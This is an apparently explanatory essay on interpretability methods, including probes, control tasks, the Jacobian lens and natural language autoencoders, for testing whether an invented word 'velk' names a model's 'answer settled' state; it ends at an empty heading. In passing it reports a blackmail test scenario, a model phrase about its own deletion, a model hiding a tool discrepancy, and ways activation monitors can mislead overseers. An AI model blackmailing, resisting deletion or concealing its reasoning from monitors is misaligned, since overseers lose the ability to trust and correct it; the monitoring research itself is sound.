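Suppose one run labels 40 of 100 passages "velk", another labels 30, and the two agree on 82 (all made-up numbers). Chance alone would produce agreement of 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.54, so κ is (0.82 − 0.54)/0.46, or about 0.61. That is moderate agreement, weaker than the raw 82% suggests. The direction comes last because the subtraction always produces one, whether or not the word was used consistently, and people are less likely to check once they have a vector called "velk".

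The spelling matters because models can coin and interpret words by the usual rules of word formation. *KoAGE* (2026) tests them on recent Korean coinages. Models rarely invented the same word as people, but a single model built its word in the same way as the human one in 82% of cases. Models interpreted a new word correctly from its form alone only 27–37% of the time, depending on the subject, but chose the right word to fit a sentence 86–93% of the time. So a model that coins "answer-stillness" may later sort passages by what "answer" and "stillness" suggest, without using any internal state. "Velk" suggests less, but the sentences around it can also give clues to its meaning.

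This procedure probably fails most often because the runs agree for the wrong reason. Suppose the model first explained "velk" as "the quiet after the answer has landed", and five fresh runs then sort 200 passages with a κ of 0.80. Resampling shows that the answer is settled in 62% of the passages they labeled velk and in 58% of the rest. The runs agreed because they all relied on phrases such as "so the total must be". A direction computed from their sorting might separate new passages almost perfectly, but it would detect concluding phrases rather than a settled answer.

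High agreement doesn't rule this out, and it may even make people less suspicious. Low agreement is easier to interpret, since it suggests the word was improvised for one conversation and has no settled use. The word may also name something real that its inventor didn't intend, such as a marker for the end of a calculation. In that case, people can keep the word but should drop the original explanation.

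### What each route ties the word to

Starting from the state means naming it by pointing to a sample of activations and describing which part of them counts. The word can therefore refer to an internal state even if the model never learns the word. If the labels are bad, the word will name the wrong thing, and everyone may use it consistently for years before noticing.

Neologism learning ties a word to outputs, which are at best symptoms of a state. The word comes to stand for whatever input makes the frozen model produce answers like the examples. Velk is even harder to capture this way because it isn't a style of answer. A model asked for "a velk answer" might just write as though it had already made up its mind.

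A word can also get its meaning from description alone. *Concept Tokens* (Sastre and Rosá, 2026) trained an embedding for a new token on 20 paragraphs defining "hallucinations", the false statements that models present as fact, with the token in place of the word. Telling a Llama model not to produce what the token named cut hallucinated answers from 28.7% to 21.9%. But correct answers also fell, from 25.1% to 17.6%, because the model more often declined to answer. Putting the definitions in the prompt gave almost the same totals. The token captured the definitions' content but didn't help the model tell which of its answers were false. A "velk" token trained only on its definition would probably have the same weakness.

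The word-first procedure and output training both rely on recognition. In output training, however, resampling determines which uses of the word are correct, so the model can be wrong by a standard independent of its own judgment.

Researchers can combine the routes. *We're talking past our models* first found a direction, steered the model with it, and then trained a new word on the resulting text. Responses to the word had higher projections on the direction than the steered text did. This ties a word the model can read to a measured direction, although the word is still learned from the steered text rather than from the direction itself, and it may pick up side effects of the steering.

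For velk, the best plan is probably to find the direction from resampled passages, then use resampling labels from other questions to teach the model to write the word. The direction and the model's use of the word would then come from separate data. Researchers should also set aside a third group of questions before they start, because they will need some that were not used to fit either the direction or the word.

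## Checking the word against an activation probe

To check the word "velk", researchers can now use the held-out questions to test whether a linear probe separates settled passages from unsettled ones. This is a diagnostic use of probes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) recounts that probes were first used this way, to find out what information a frozen model's activations contain, and that developers have since turned them into safety monitors.

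### Training and scoring

The probe's output, *p = σ(w·h + b)*, is now the probability that a passage is settled. Each training passage has a label *y*, which is 1 if resampling shows that the answer is settled and 0 if not. Training adjusts *w* and *b* to reduce the average of

*L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]*.

If the probe gives a settled passage a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11. If it gives the same passage 0.1, the loss is 2.30, so confident mistakes add the most to the loss. Since *w* has thousands of entries, the probe can also fit chance patterns in a small sample. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) takes the common precautions of penalizing large weights and holding back a fifth of the examples for testing. For velk, researchers should hold back whole questions, because the text up to sentence 20 of a chain is nearly the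 same as the text up to sentence 21. If the probe trained on one and was tested on the other, the test example would hardly be new.

Two common scores are AUROC and expected calibration error. AUROC is the chance that a random settled passage gets a higher *p* than a random unsettled one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Expected calibration error is calculated by sorting the predictions into bins and averaging the gap between the predicted probability and the actual share of settled passages. A probe that gave every settled passage 0.99 and every unsettled one 0.90 would rank them perfectly but be very poorly calibrated.

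### Layer, position and threshold

Researchers make three choices before they report a probe's score, and the first is which layer to probe. If they try every layer on the test questions and report the best score, that score is partly luck. *Why2Speak* (2026) avoids this by choosing the layer using only the training data.

The second is the token position the probe reads. A probe on the last token of a passage supports the claim that the information is present at that point. Boppana and colleagues needed to pool many tokens, which supports only the weaker claim that the information is somewhere in the text so far. Position also affects what a probe can find. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* placed two probes at the token just before a small Qwen model first named a wrong candidate. One identified the candidate about to appear in 97% of cases, while the other identified the final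 answer in 22%, compared with 19% by guessing.

The third choice is the probe score above which a passage counts as settled. Boppana and colleagues called a chain high-confidence only if the probe started at 90% or more for one answer and never dropped below that, and 215 of 522 chains qualified. A different threshold would have changed that count. For velk, a lower threshold catches more settled passages but also mislabels more unsettled ones, and researchers should set the threshold before they look at the test questions.

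### When settled passages are rare

Suppose the probe flags 84 of 100 settled test passages and 12 of 100 unsettled ones. Of the 96 passages it flags, 84 are settled, so its precision is 87.5%.

That figure depends on the researchers having picked equal numbers of each kind. Suppose only 10% of passages in ordinary use are settled. Out of 1,000 passages, 100 are settled and the probe flags 84 of them. The other 900 are unsettled and it flags 12% of those, or 108. Precision is now

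*84 / (84 + 108) ≈ 44%*.

Someone who says "the model is in velk here" because of a flag would be wrong more often than right. The flag is still informative, since it raises the probability that a passage is settled from 10% to 44%, and only 16 of the 808 passages without a flag are settled. These results limit what a flag can establish about a single passage, but they aren't evidence against velk's existence.

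Datta and colleagues' forced answers suggest that the share of settled passages varies a great deal between tasks. If 80% of passages were settled, the same made-up probe would have a precision of 97%. A stricter threshold also raises precision. If the probe flagged 60 of 100 settled passages and 2 of 100 unsettled ones, its precision with 10% of passages settled would rise to 77%, but it would miss 40% of the settled passages.

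The 44% precision estimate is itself uncertain. With 12 false alarms in 100 independent passages, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 20%, which would put precision between 57% and 32%. If researchers discarded borderline passages, following the suggestion in the labelling scheme for velk, the test set also overstates how well the probe would perform on ordinary text, which contains many such passages.

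### New subjects, new formats

The first control is to test the probe on subjects and formats that were not in its training data. According to *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), earlier researchers found that truth probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on others, while training on more than 40 datasets largely fixed the problem. The paper's explanation is that a model has some directions that track truth in general and others that track it only within one domain. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) also reports that probes trained on plain statements failed on their negations.

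A velk probe trained on arithmetic and law should be tested on chemistry, and one trained on open questions should be tested on multiple choice. If a probe works only on arithmetic, it may be detecting only that the model has settled on a number. The people who coined the word would then have to narrow its meaning or search again for the state they meant.

### Random labels

A flexible probe can learn labels that have nothing to do with the property it is meant to detect. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this with probes trained to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same list of 45, so that "cat" might always count as a preposition, and trained probes to predict those tags. They called the difference between the two accuracies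 *selectivity*. A linear probe got 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points, so its high accuracy on real tags was much weaker evidence about ELMo.

In a chain of reasoning, a probe's most obvious shortcut is to use position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the control to test for this. One version gives every activation at the same position the same random label, so a probe can learn the labels only from position. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. The real probes beat this second control by an average of 0.284 AUROC in a Llama model and 0.263 in a Qwen model, so they were detecting more than position. Velk's coiners could use the second control by shuffling labels among passages that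 end at the same sentence number. They might also keep each sequence's labels together when shuffling, as *Refit the Probe* (2026) does, to preserve the usual pattern in which a chain starts unsettled and ends settled.

A high score on random labels can be a sign that the probe learned the task by itself, but it doesn't prove this. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one type of probe reached 74% on random part-of-speech tags, although other tests suggested that it had little capacity to learn the task by itself. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't contain the answers to a random task. If an activation identifies the word, a probe can use that to look up the word's random tag.

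### What neutral text shares

Activations also have large components in common that have nothing to do with the state under study. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, a November study of two small Qwen models, tested what happens when researchers remove them. They computed directions for eight emotions, much as Anthropic did for Claude, by comparing texts about one emotion with texts about the other seven. They then found the main components of variation in 12,810 neutral texts and subtracted those from each emotion direction:

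*v′ = v − UUᵀv*,

where the columns of *U* are the neutral components. A single component accounted for more than 99% of the neutral variation at the layers they used. Removing the neutral components raised the average AUROC for recognising emotions from 0.62 to 0.88 in the smaller model and from 0.61 to 0.89 in the larger.

The cleaned directions were no better at telling positive texts from negative ones. On tweets, accuracy in the smaller model fell from 88.7% to 88.0%. Subtraction can apparently remove something useful along with the noise, so it makes sense to report both versions. For velk, suitable neutral text might be stories and descriptions that have no final answer to settle and are about as long as the reasoning.

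### What the output already shows

A probe may pass all these tests and still add nothing to what anyone could learn from the text or the model's output probabilities. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading every score against a floor, which is how well simple inputs predict the property, and a ceiling, which is how well the full input could. The share of the available room that a probe recovers is

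*(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)*.

In a made-up case, sentence number and stock phrases explain 0.40 of the variation in how settled passages are, the probe explains 0.60, and the full input could explain 0.90. The probe therefore recovers 40% of the gap between the 0.40 floor and the 0.90 ceiling. If the floor were 0.58, the probe would add only 0.02. Garg applied a text-based floor to the well-known claims that language models represent geography, the Othello board, truth and their users' demographics. Some claims held up, and the text largely explained others.

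In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure of mathematics*, Gangloff (2026) found that directions for mathematical concepts reflected how closely the concepts were related, but the floor, set by word statistics from the same texts, did so at least as well. After Gangloff removed what those statistics explained, the effect disappeared. The results in *Why2Speak* are more encouraging for velk. Its probes beat a text classifier only slightly before the model reasoned, but by a wide margin afterwards.

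The model's own output probabilities are a harder baseline for a probe to beat than its text. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), output probabilities detected false answers better than activation probes did in six of seven models with more than 410 million parameters. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) added activations to other predictors of when a model's answers depend on a physics shortcut. AUROC rose from 0.705 to 0.772, but the 95% interval for the gain just included zero.

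Khan and colleagues ran the clearest version of this test. For each text, they took the model's *margin*, the log-probability of answering "positive" minus that of answering "negative". They trained one classifier on the margin alone and another on the margin plus the eight emotion scores. On tweets, the emotion scores raised accuracy from 85.9% to 92.1% in the smaller model and from 92.5% to 94.0% in the larger. They then froze the classifiers and applied them to 20,000 Amazon reviews. There, adding the emotion scores to the margin changed accuracy by +1.58, +0.04, +0.52 and −0.30 percentage points, depending on the model and the training data. All four classifiers with emotion scores beat the uncorrected model, so without the margin-only baseline, the emotion scores could have seemed to help in every case.

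Velk's equivalent of the margin is the probability that the model assigns to its answer when researchers interrupt it. They could train one classifier on that probability and the sentence number, train another that also uses the projection, and compare the two on new subjects. If the projection doesn't improve the classifier's predictions, the probe would no longer be separate evidence for velk, though velk might still exist, since an internal state can show fully in the output.

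### Forecasts fixed in advance

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, July 2026) is the closest thing so far to a real test of velk. It studies Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to predict news events. The model reads a question and some retrieved articles, reasons in writing, and gives an answer with a probability that the answer is right. When it stated a probability of about 0.93, it was right 70% of the time, and at 0.75 only 44% of the time.

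The researchers trained probes to predict from the activations whether an answer would prove correct. They tried all 36 layers, seven stopping points in the reasoning and three ways of pooling tokens, and chose layer 21, late in the reasoning. The probe ranked right answers above wrong ones about as well as the stated probabilities did, with an AUROC of 0.76 for both, but it was much better calibrated, with an error of 0.044 against 0.093. It was also better calibrated on sports questions and on questions from Al Jazeera, though by a smaller margin. In two larger GLM models not trained for this forecasting task, probes cut the calibration error from 0.287 to 0.054 and from 0.255 to 0.102. Probes trained on shuffled labels performed near chance.

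Probes didn't outperform stated confidence in every test. On competition maths, a Qwen model trained to state its confidence well had a calibration error of 0.125 after a standard correction, compared with 0.143 for the probe, although the probe was better at ranking.

Sarfati and colleagues also removed articles from the prompt one at a time. In 460 cases this moved the stated probability by more than 0.05, and in 107 of those the written reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance. The probe's reading still moved in those 107 cases, and 78.5% of the time it moved in the same direction as the stated probability. When the researchers planted a misleading article instead, the model usually treated it as true and cited it in its written reasoning.

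The evidence for early commitment came from a larger model, Eternis-Forecaster 32B, and from forced answers rather than probes. When forced to answer without reasoning, the model matched its most common reasoned answer on 67% of the main test questions, and on 64% and 56% of two other sets. Its stated confidence was nearly the same with or without reasoning. Reasoning improved accuracy on the main test by only 1.9 percentage points. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it in 4% of cases and ended in the same wrong answer in 72%.

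Forecasts are often fixed before the reasoning starts, and activations contain information about confidence that the model misstates. But the probes were trained to detect correctness, and a model can be firmly settled on a wrong answer. The study did not include a probe trained to detect settling itself.

### Decodable information may go unused

Suppose two entries of an activation always have the same value, but later layers use only the first. A probe on the second entry could be perfectly accurate, yet changing that entry would not affect what the model does. Probes are trained only to predict, so training does not favour the entry that the model uses.

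The information a probe detects can also affect something other than what the probe's name suggests. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* reports an exploratory experiment that swapped the activation just before one candidate's name for the activation just before another's. The model then named the other candidate next in 70% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%, compared with 0.3% without a swap.

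The most important distinction for velk is between an answer that a probe can decode and one that is fixed, because velk is supposed to be the state that holds an answer in place against contrary text. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used a probe at the last token before the reasoning began to predict models' yes-or-no answers. On questions about whether a sentence contains an anachronism, AUROC was between 0.988 and 1.000 in five models. Yet when the researchers replaced the reasoning with a misleading version, more than half of the answers they tested flipped in every model. An observer could have used the probe to predict the likely answer, but nothing was holding that answer in place against the misleading text.

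Khan and colleagues tried to measure whether the model uses the emotion directions by removing them from its activations. On tweets, accuracy fell 2.39 and 1.10 percentage points more than when they removed random directions with the same total effect on the activations. On film reviews, the extra drops were 0.66 and 0.57 points, and neither was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The emotion directions also overlap heavily with a plain positive-negative direction, so even the drops on tweets may have little to do with emotion in particular.

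### A criterion that anything can meet

Labels are expensive, and for some properties nobody has any. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) tried to find what a model knows without them. Its method, contrast-consistent search, writes each yes-or-no question twice, once with "Yes" after it and once with "No". A probe gives the two versions probabilities *p₊* and *p₋* of being true, and training reduces

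*[p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)²*.

The first term falls as the sum of the two probabilities approaches one, and the second falls as the probe becomes more confident. The researchers hoped that few features of a model besides its knowledge would behave this way.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes-or-no feature of the questions minimizes the loss used in contrast-consistent search (CCS). If a feature *f* is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, setting *p₊ = f* and *p₋ = 1 − f* makes both terms of the loss zero, whether *f* tracks the correct answer or the presence of the letter Q.

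"Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" also reports experiments, because the proof leaves open which feature training will find in practice. The researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy on whether a review was positive dropped to chance, and many of them had learned to distinguish perfectly between prompts ending in "Banana" and prompts ending in "Shed". When the prompt included a line such as "Alice thinks it is positive", the probes learned Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Simpler methods of finding the most prominent pattern behaved similarly, which suggests that the consistency criterion had little effect on what the probes learned.

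Later methods still depend on prominence. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that its algorithm did no better than guessing when the "better" poem was secretly defined as the one that mentioned the sun. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of techniques, including some trained on easier questions with labels. When the task was to judge the factual accuracy of politicians' statements, most of the techniques picked up political leaning instead. Training sets made up mostly of one kind of example also caused problems, and combining methods only partly helped.

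A search for velk without labels, using only the criterion that a direction is low at the start of a chain, jumps once and stays high, could instead find any feature that switches on once, such as "the model has written an equals sign". Labels from resampling rule out the equals-sign feature as long as equals signs also appear in unsettled passages, but the probe can still learn any feature that happens to match the labels. The Alice experiment suggests inserting "Alice is certain that the answer is 96" into unsettled passages, using resampling to keep only those that remain unsettled, and checking whether the probe's reading rises. If it does, the probe is responding at least partly to certainty that the text attributes to someone else.

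## Checking the word with tools that translate activations into English

A probe gives one number for a property that researchers chose in advance. If the velk probe is responding to something else, the number won't show what that is. Two tools that Anthropic published in 2026 turn an activation into English without anyone specifying what to look for, so they might show what else is present when the probe's reading is high. Velk is a difficult case for both tools because English has no word for it.

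### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that an activation makes a model more likely to write, immediately or later in the text.

Multiplying a model's final activation by *W*, the matrix of all its tokens' output rows, gives every token a score. An activation from a middle layer isn't ready for that step, because later layers will transform it first. The lens approximates what those layers do. Suppose someone slightly changes the activation at layer *ℓ* and position *t*. The final-layer activations at that position and at every later position *t′* will change too, and the matrix of these rates of change is called a Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over positions and over a thousand texts:

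*J = E[∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)]*, for *t′ ≥ t*.

Applying the lens to an activation *h* then gives

*lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh))*,

where norm is the rescaling that the model itself applies before choosing a token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Sorting the tokens by score gives a list of words. In effect, the lens assigns every token a direction at layer *ℓ*, and a token ranks high when *h* has a large projection on its direction.

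An activation can lead to a word for reasons specific to one text, so the average keeps only the effects that hold across many texts. An older tool, the logit lens, leaves out *J* and mostly produces fragments in the earlier layers.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply", the lens listed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. But the lists are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and in the last few they just show the next token.

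The paper's larger claim is that these directions form a small workspace. Only about 25 of them are strongly active at once, and together they account for at most a tenth of the variance in activations. Gurnee and colleagues call the set of such combinations the J-space. They compare it to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists think makes information available for speech and reasoning.

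The researchers' best evidence comes from splitting each concept's vector into a part inside the J-space, typically 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder. They asked Claude to think of an item, such as a sport, and then swapped one part of that item's vector for the same part of another item's. Swapping only the J-space part put the new item among the five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping only the remainder. If velk lies almost entirely outside the J-space, a model could be in velk and be unable to report it.

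A state outside the J-space could still affect what the model does. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while Claude read a Spanish passage. Claude answered French when asked for the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for an author who wrote in it. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when it had to. Similarly, a state outside the J-space might keep an answer fixed without any word for that state appearing in the lens.

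### What the lens would show for velk

The basic lens can list only single tokens, and "velk" isn't one. It might just list the answer instead. When Claude silently worked out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence, the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". In the floor-tile problem it might show "96", which is the answer and not the way the model holds it.

The tool might also show several related words, such as "done", "final" and "decided". The counting example suggests that "done" can track progress through a task, so researchers would need to compare settled passages with unsettled ones of the same length. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that "done" is among the top ten words in 61% of settled passages and 58% of unsettled ones, while "decided" is among them in 34% of settled passages and 11% of unsettled ones. Only "decided" would help tell the two apart, and it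 would still be absent from the top ten in about two-thirds of settled passages.

The lens might also show nothing intelligible. Gurnee and colleagues accept that an abstract concept may be spread so thinly over many tokens that nobody could recognise it from the list. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, written at Anthropic's request, the reviewer is persuaded that models have a working memory of this kind but thinks it highly unlikely that its concepts match tokens one to one. For example, a model that splits numbers into digits probably still has a direction for twenty-two. The reviewer expects the lens to miss some concepts and produce false positives, and would use it mainly to generate hypotheses.

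The review also describes a replication on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, in which Chinese characters meaning "what does this mean" seemed to become active on ambiguous sentences and to affect how the model processed them. This result is preliminary, but it is encouraging for velk because it suggests that the lens can pick up a state of the model's processing as well as the topic of the text.

An unhelpful list wouldn't show that velk is absent. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude the same past-tense passage after two questions. When they asked what word came next, Claude continued in the right tense, but "past" never appeared in the lens. When they asked when the events took place, "past" did appear. Claude used the tense both times, but the word for it entered the J-space only when the task required it.

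A word can also appear in the lens without the state. When the researchers told Claude to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python, "python" rose sharply in the lens, but the output of a probe for real Python code, with its J-space component removed, hardly changed. So "decided" might top the list only because the text is about deciding. One control would be to choose a point where resampling shows the answer is still open and tell the model to imagine that it has made up its mind. If "decided" then appears as strongly as it does in settled passages, it isn't evidence of velk.

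Researchers can also apply the lens to the velk direction *v* by finding the combination of token directions closest to it. Suppose this combination accounts for 6% of *v*'s squared length (a made-up figure). That wouldn't count against velk, since concepts with ordinary names did no better. But the angle between *v* and the combination would be about 76 degrees (its cosine is √0.06). The English words would describe only a small part of the direction, so they would be a poor reason to rename it.

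If researchers have already taught the model to write "velk" as a new token with output row *r*, the word's lens direction is *Jᵀr*. They don't need to recompute *J*, because it doesn't depend on the vocabulary. This direction shows what makes the model likely to write "velk", whereas *v* shows what differs when the answer is settled. If projections on *Jᵀr* don't rise in settled passages, the model has probably learned to write the word in response to something else.

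### From tokens to phrases

Gurnee and colleagues tried two ways around the single-token limit. For the *template lens*, Claude wrote passages that stopped just before each of about 12,700 common words. The researchers averaged the activations at the end of each word's passages, subtracted the overall average, and adjusted the result for how much activations normally vary, much as one does to improve a difference-in-means detector.

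In the scenario where Claude could blackmail an executive, the original lens showed only "black", while the template lens showed "blackmail". The template lens worked about equally well for concepts of one to four tokens, but it sometimes skipped intermediate steps and showed the eventual answer too early. A few words also kept appearing where they were irrelevant.

No natural passages of this kind exist for "velk", because nobody writes sentences that end in that word. Researchers could use a phrase such as "already made up its mind" instead, but the resulting direction would detect when the phrase is about to appear, and a model can be in velk while writing about something unrelated, such as floor tiles.

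The *oracle lens* doesn't need a list of phrases. Researchers train one model to predict a template direction for any phrase, and another to propose phrases whose directions add up to roughly a given activation. In Claude Haiku 4.5, the phrases explained 31% of the variance on average, after a similar adjustment. At most positions the phrases were predictions of the upcoming text, but at full stops and line breaks they were sometimes comments on the situation. At the timestamp of an email announcing that an AI system would be wiped, one phrase was "This would be equivalent to my own deletion". Velk's activations come from the ends of sentences, where this tool is more likely to produce such comments.

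### Natural language autoencoders

An autoencoder compresses its input into a code and rebuilds the input from that code. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses a short English text as the code.

The method uses two adapted copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives a prompt asking for a description, with the activation inserted where a word's embedding would normally go, and writes a text *z*. The *reconstructor* has only the layers up to the one that the activation came from. It reads *z*, without seeing the original activation, and produces an estimate of it, *R(z)*. Training reduces the average squared distance between the two,

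*L = E‖h − R(z)‖²*.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for texts that lead to a better reconstruction. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

*FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²*,

where *h̄* is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The Claude autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

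This objective doesn't require readable English, and in early experiments some runs produced garbled text even as the score rose. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a model would be attending to at the end of a passage. This step alone gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. They then penalized the verbalizer for drifting far from this style of writing.

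The verbalizer outputs ordinary prose, so it can describe a state that has no name. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a software tool for a sum whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that answer, and a separate method for tracing which features affect an output supported this. The case comes close to velk because an answer fixed early survived contrary evidence, although here the evidence was wrong and 491 was right.

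Individual descriptions are unreliable. They contain false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which further training didn't reduce. Claims about general themes were more often right than claims about details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more often right than isolated ones. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check only claims about the text. A claim that the model has settled on 96 can't be checked by rereading the text, but it can be checked by resampling.

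The researchers also tested descriptions by editing them. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally completed with a line ending in "rabbit". The description at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and took the difference:

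*Δ = R(edited text) − R(original text)*.

They then added Δ to the activation at the line break. At a high enough strength, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. It worked about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

### A text can identify a state without describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a good reconstruction shows only that a text contains enough information to identify an activation. The text's claims about the activation may still be false. In one of their examples, a state is described as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to identify the activation. If so, deleting the second would not lower the reconstruction score, and replacing it with a false claim would lower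 the score only if the new wording moved the reconstruction further from the target.

For velk, a description might read "near the end of a sum about floor tiles, total 96, no longer considering alternatives". The tiles, the total and the position could be almost enough to identify the activation, leaving the last clause, the only one about velk, untested.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had deleted individual claims to measure each one's contribution. Removing true claims damaged the reconstruction more than removing false ones, and removing false claims related to the text damaged it more than removing unrelated false ones. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that the score rewards closeness, and that true claims do well because they are usually the closest. The differences were noisy, and all the claims concerned the text, so the experiment doesn't settle the objection for claims about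 processing.

Šekrst and Geld connect their point to Kripke's distinction between fixing what a word refers to and giving its meaning. Le Verrier used his description only to pick out Neptune. Similarly, an autoencoder's description could help the coiners of "velk" pick out a state even if it misdescribed what the state does. The objection is therefore weaker against using these descriptions to name a state than against using them to explain it. The qua problem still remains, because the description identifies the whole activation.

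### Whether interventions answer the objection

Šekrst and Geld argue that the rabbit-to-mouse edit, which seems to show that the words in a description matter, works by leading the reconstructor to a different region of activation space. They say the evidence about what the state does comes from steering the model and watching the output. A false word that led to the same region would have produced an equally high reconstruction score.

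That seems right about the score, but it is a weaker objection to the method as a whole, since researchers could steer every time. Šekrst and Geld propose something like this themselves. Researchers would edit the clause about what a state does. If the reconstruction didn't change, they would mark the clause as unverified. If it did, they would steer the model with the difference and check whether its behavior matched the clause.

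Even then, a success can be hard to interpret. In another experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a prompt that asked Claude for an odd number but indicated a reward for even ones. Claude usually gave an even number. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description and steered with the difference vector, Claude gave odd numbers more often. This is stronger evidence than the couplet because the edit didn't specify which kind of number to write. The researchers concluded that the description had captured one of the model's beliefs. Šekrst and Geld answer that the difference vector may act like an extra instruction in the prompt, and that a belief, a representation of the instructions and a disposition to give certain answers would all respond the same way. The effect was also fragile, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that it didn't seem to replicate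 through Claude's public interface.

Δ depends only on the two texts, so it could push the model towards "mouse" even if the original activation had nothing to do with rabbits. For velk, researchers should delete "no longer considering alternatives" without replacing it, and steer with the resulting Δ. If the clause was true, the answer should become easier to change. The same steering should do much less at unsettled points, where there is no velk to remove.

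Šekrst and Geld's most serious worry is that independent checks are missing where people most want them, such as when a model may be hiding its aims. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) announced the method as "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", and Šekrst and Geld fear that policymakers will treat such texts as testimony. Velk is easier to check, because resampling provides a record, independent of the verbalizer, of whether the answer was settled.

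### Swapping the meanings of words

Researchers in emergent communication study the codes that artificial agents develop when they have to cooperate. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) treats the verbalizer and the reconstructor as two such agents and proves that their score can't show whether their words have the usual meanings.

The proof is short. Let *V* be the verbalizer and *R* the reconstructor, and let *σ* be any rule that replaces each text with a different one and can be reversed. Apply *σ* to everything the verbalizer writes, and have the reconstructor undo it before reading. The result is

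*(R ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ V) = R ∘ V*,

so every reconstruction, and therefore the score, stays exactly the same. If *σ* swaps "settled" with "undecided", the descriptions will be wrong about velk every time without losing anything. The warm start makes such a swap unlikely in practice, but the score couldn't detect it. Denamganaï also cites an autoencoder that researchers deliberately started on implausible descriptions. It scored 0.68, against 0.70 for a normal one, although judges found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, against 7.6%.

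Denamganaï then tested what a reader can learn from the descriptions, using about 95 conversations for each of two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. In each test, the reader ranked one true account of a conversation against eight false ones. A score of 0% matches a baseline in which the reader gets evidence from the wrong conversation, and 100% is a perfect ranking. Readers scored 58–74% for Qwen when the false accounts came from other conversations. When the false accounts were copies of the true one with a detail or two changed, a language model reading the descriptions scored only 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. The same language model scored 92–100% when it read the conversation itself.

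This fits Šekrst and Geld's argument well. The descriptions identified the conversation but barely helped distinguish a true account from a similar false one. Denamganaï argues that this happens because training never requires the verbalizer to rule out a rival account. Private codes between the two copies didn't explain the failure. The autoencoders for Claude are much larger and may do better.

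A second test is more relevant to velk because it concerned the model's processing. Denamganaï ran models on multiple-choice questions with and without hints to find out when a hint had caused the answer. A linear probe could detect this from the activations, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint. So a probe for velk may be right even if the descriptions never mention that an answer is settled.

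Researchers can also ask about velk directly with an *activation oracle*, a version of the model fine-tuned to answer questions about activations placed in its prompt. It is trained on questions with known answers, such as questions about a hidden instruction. Denamganaï gave one a general request to describe the Qwen activations, and the judge reading its answers gained 19% on the altered accounts. A specific question, such as "Has the model settled on an answer?", is more convenient, but the oracle may guess the answer from the wording. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles, simple rewording changed the scores by about 10% in either direction, and one oracle confidently invented a reason for an answer. Researchers should therefore ask the oracle the same question about settled and unsettled passages that look alike, and also ask the opposite question.

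### Adding "velk" to the description

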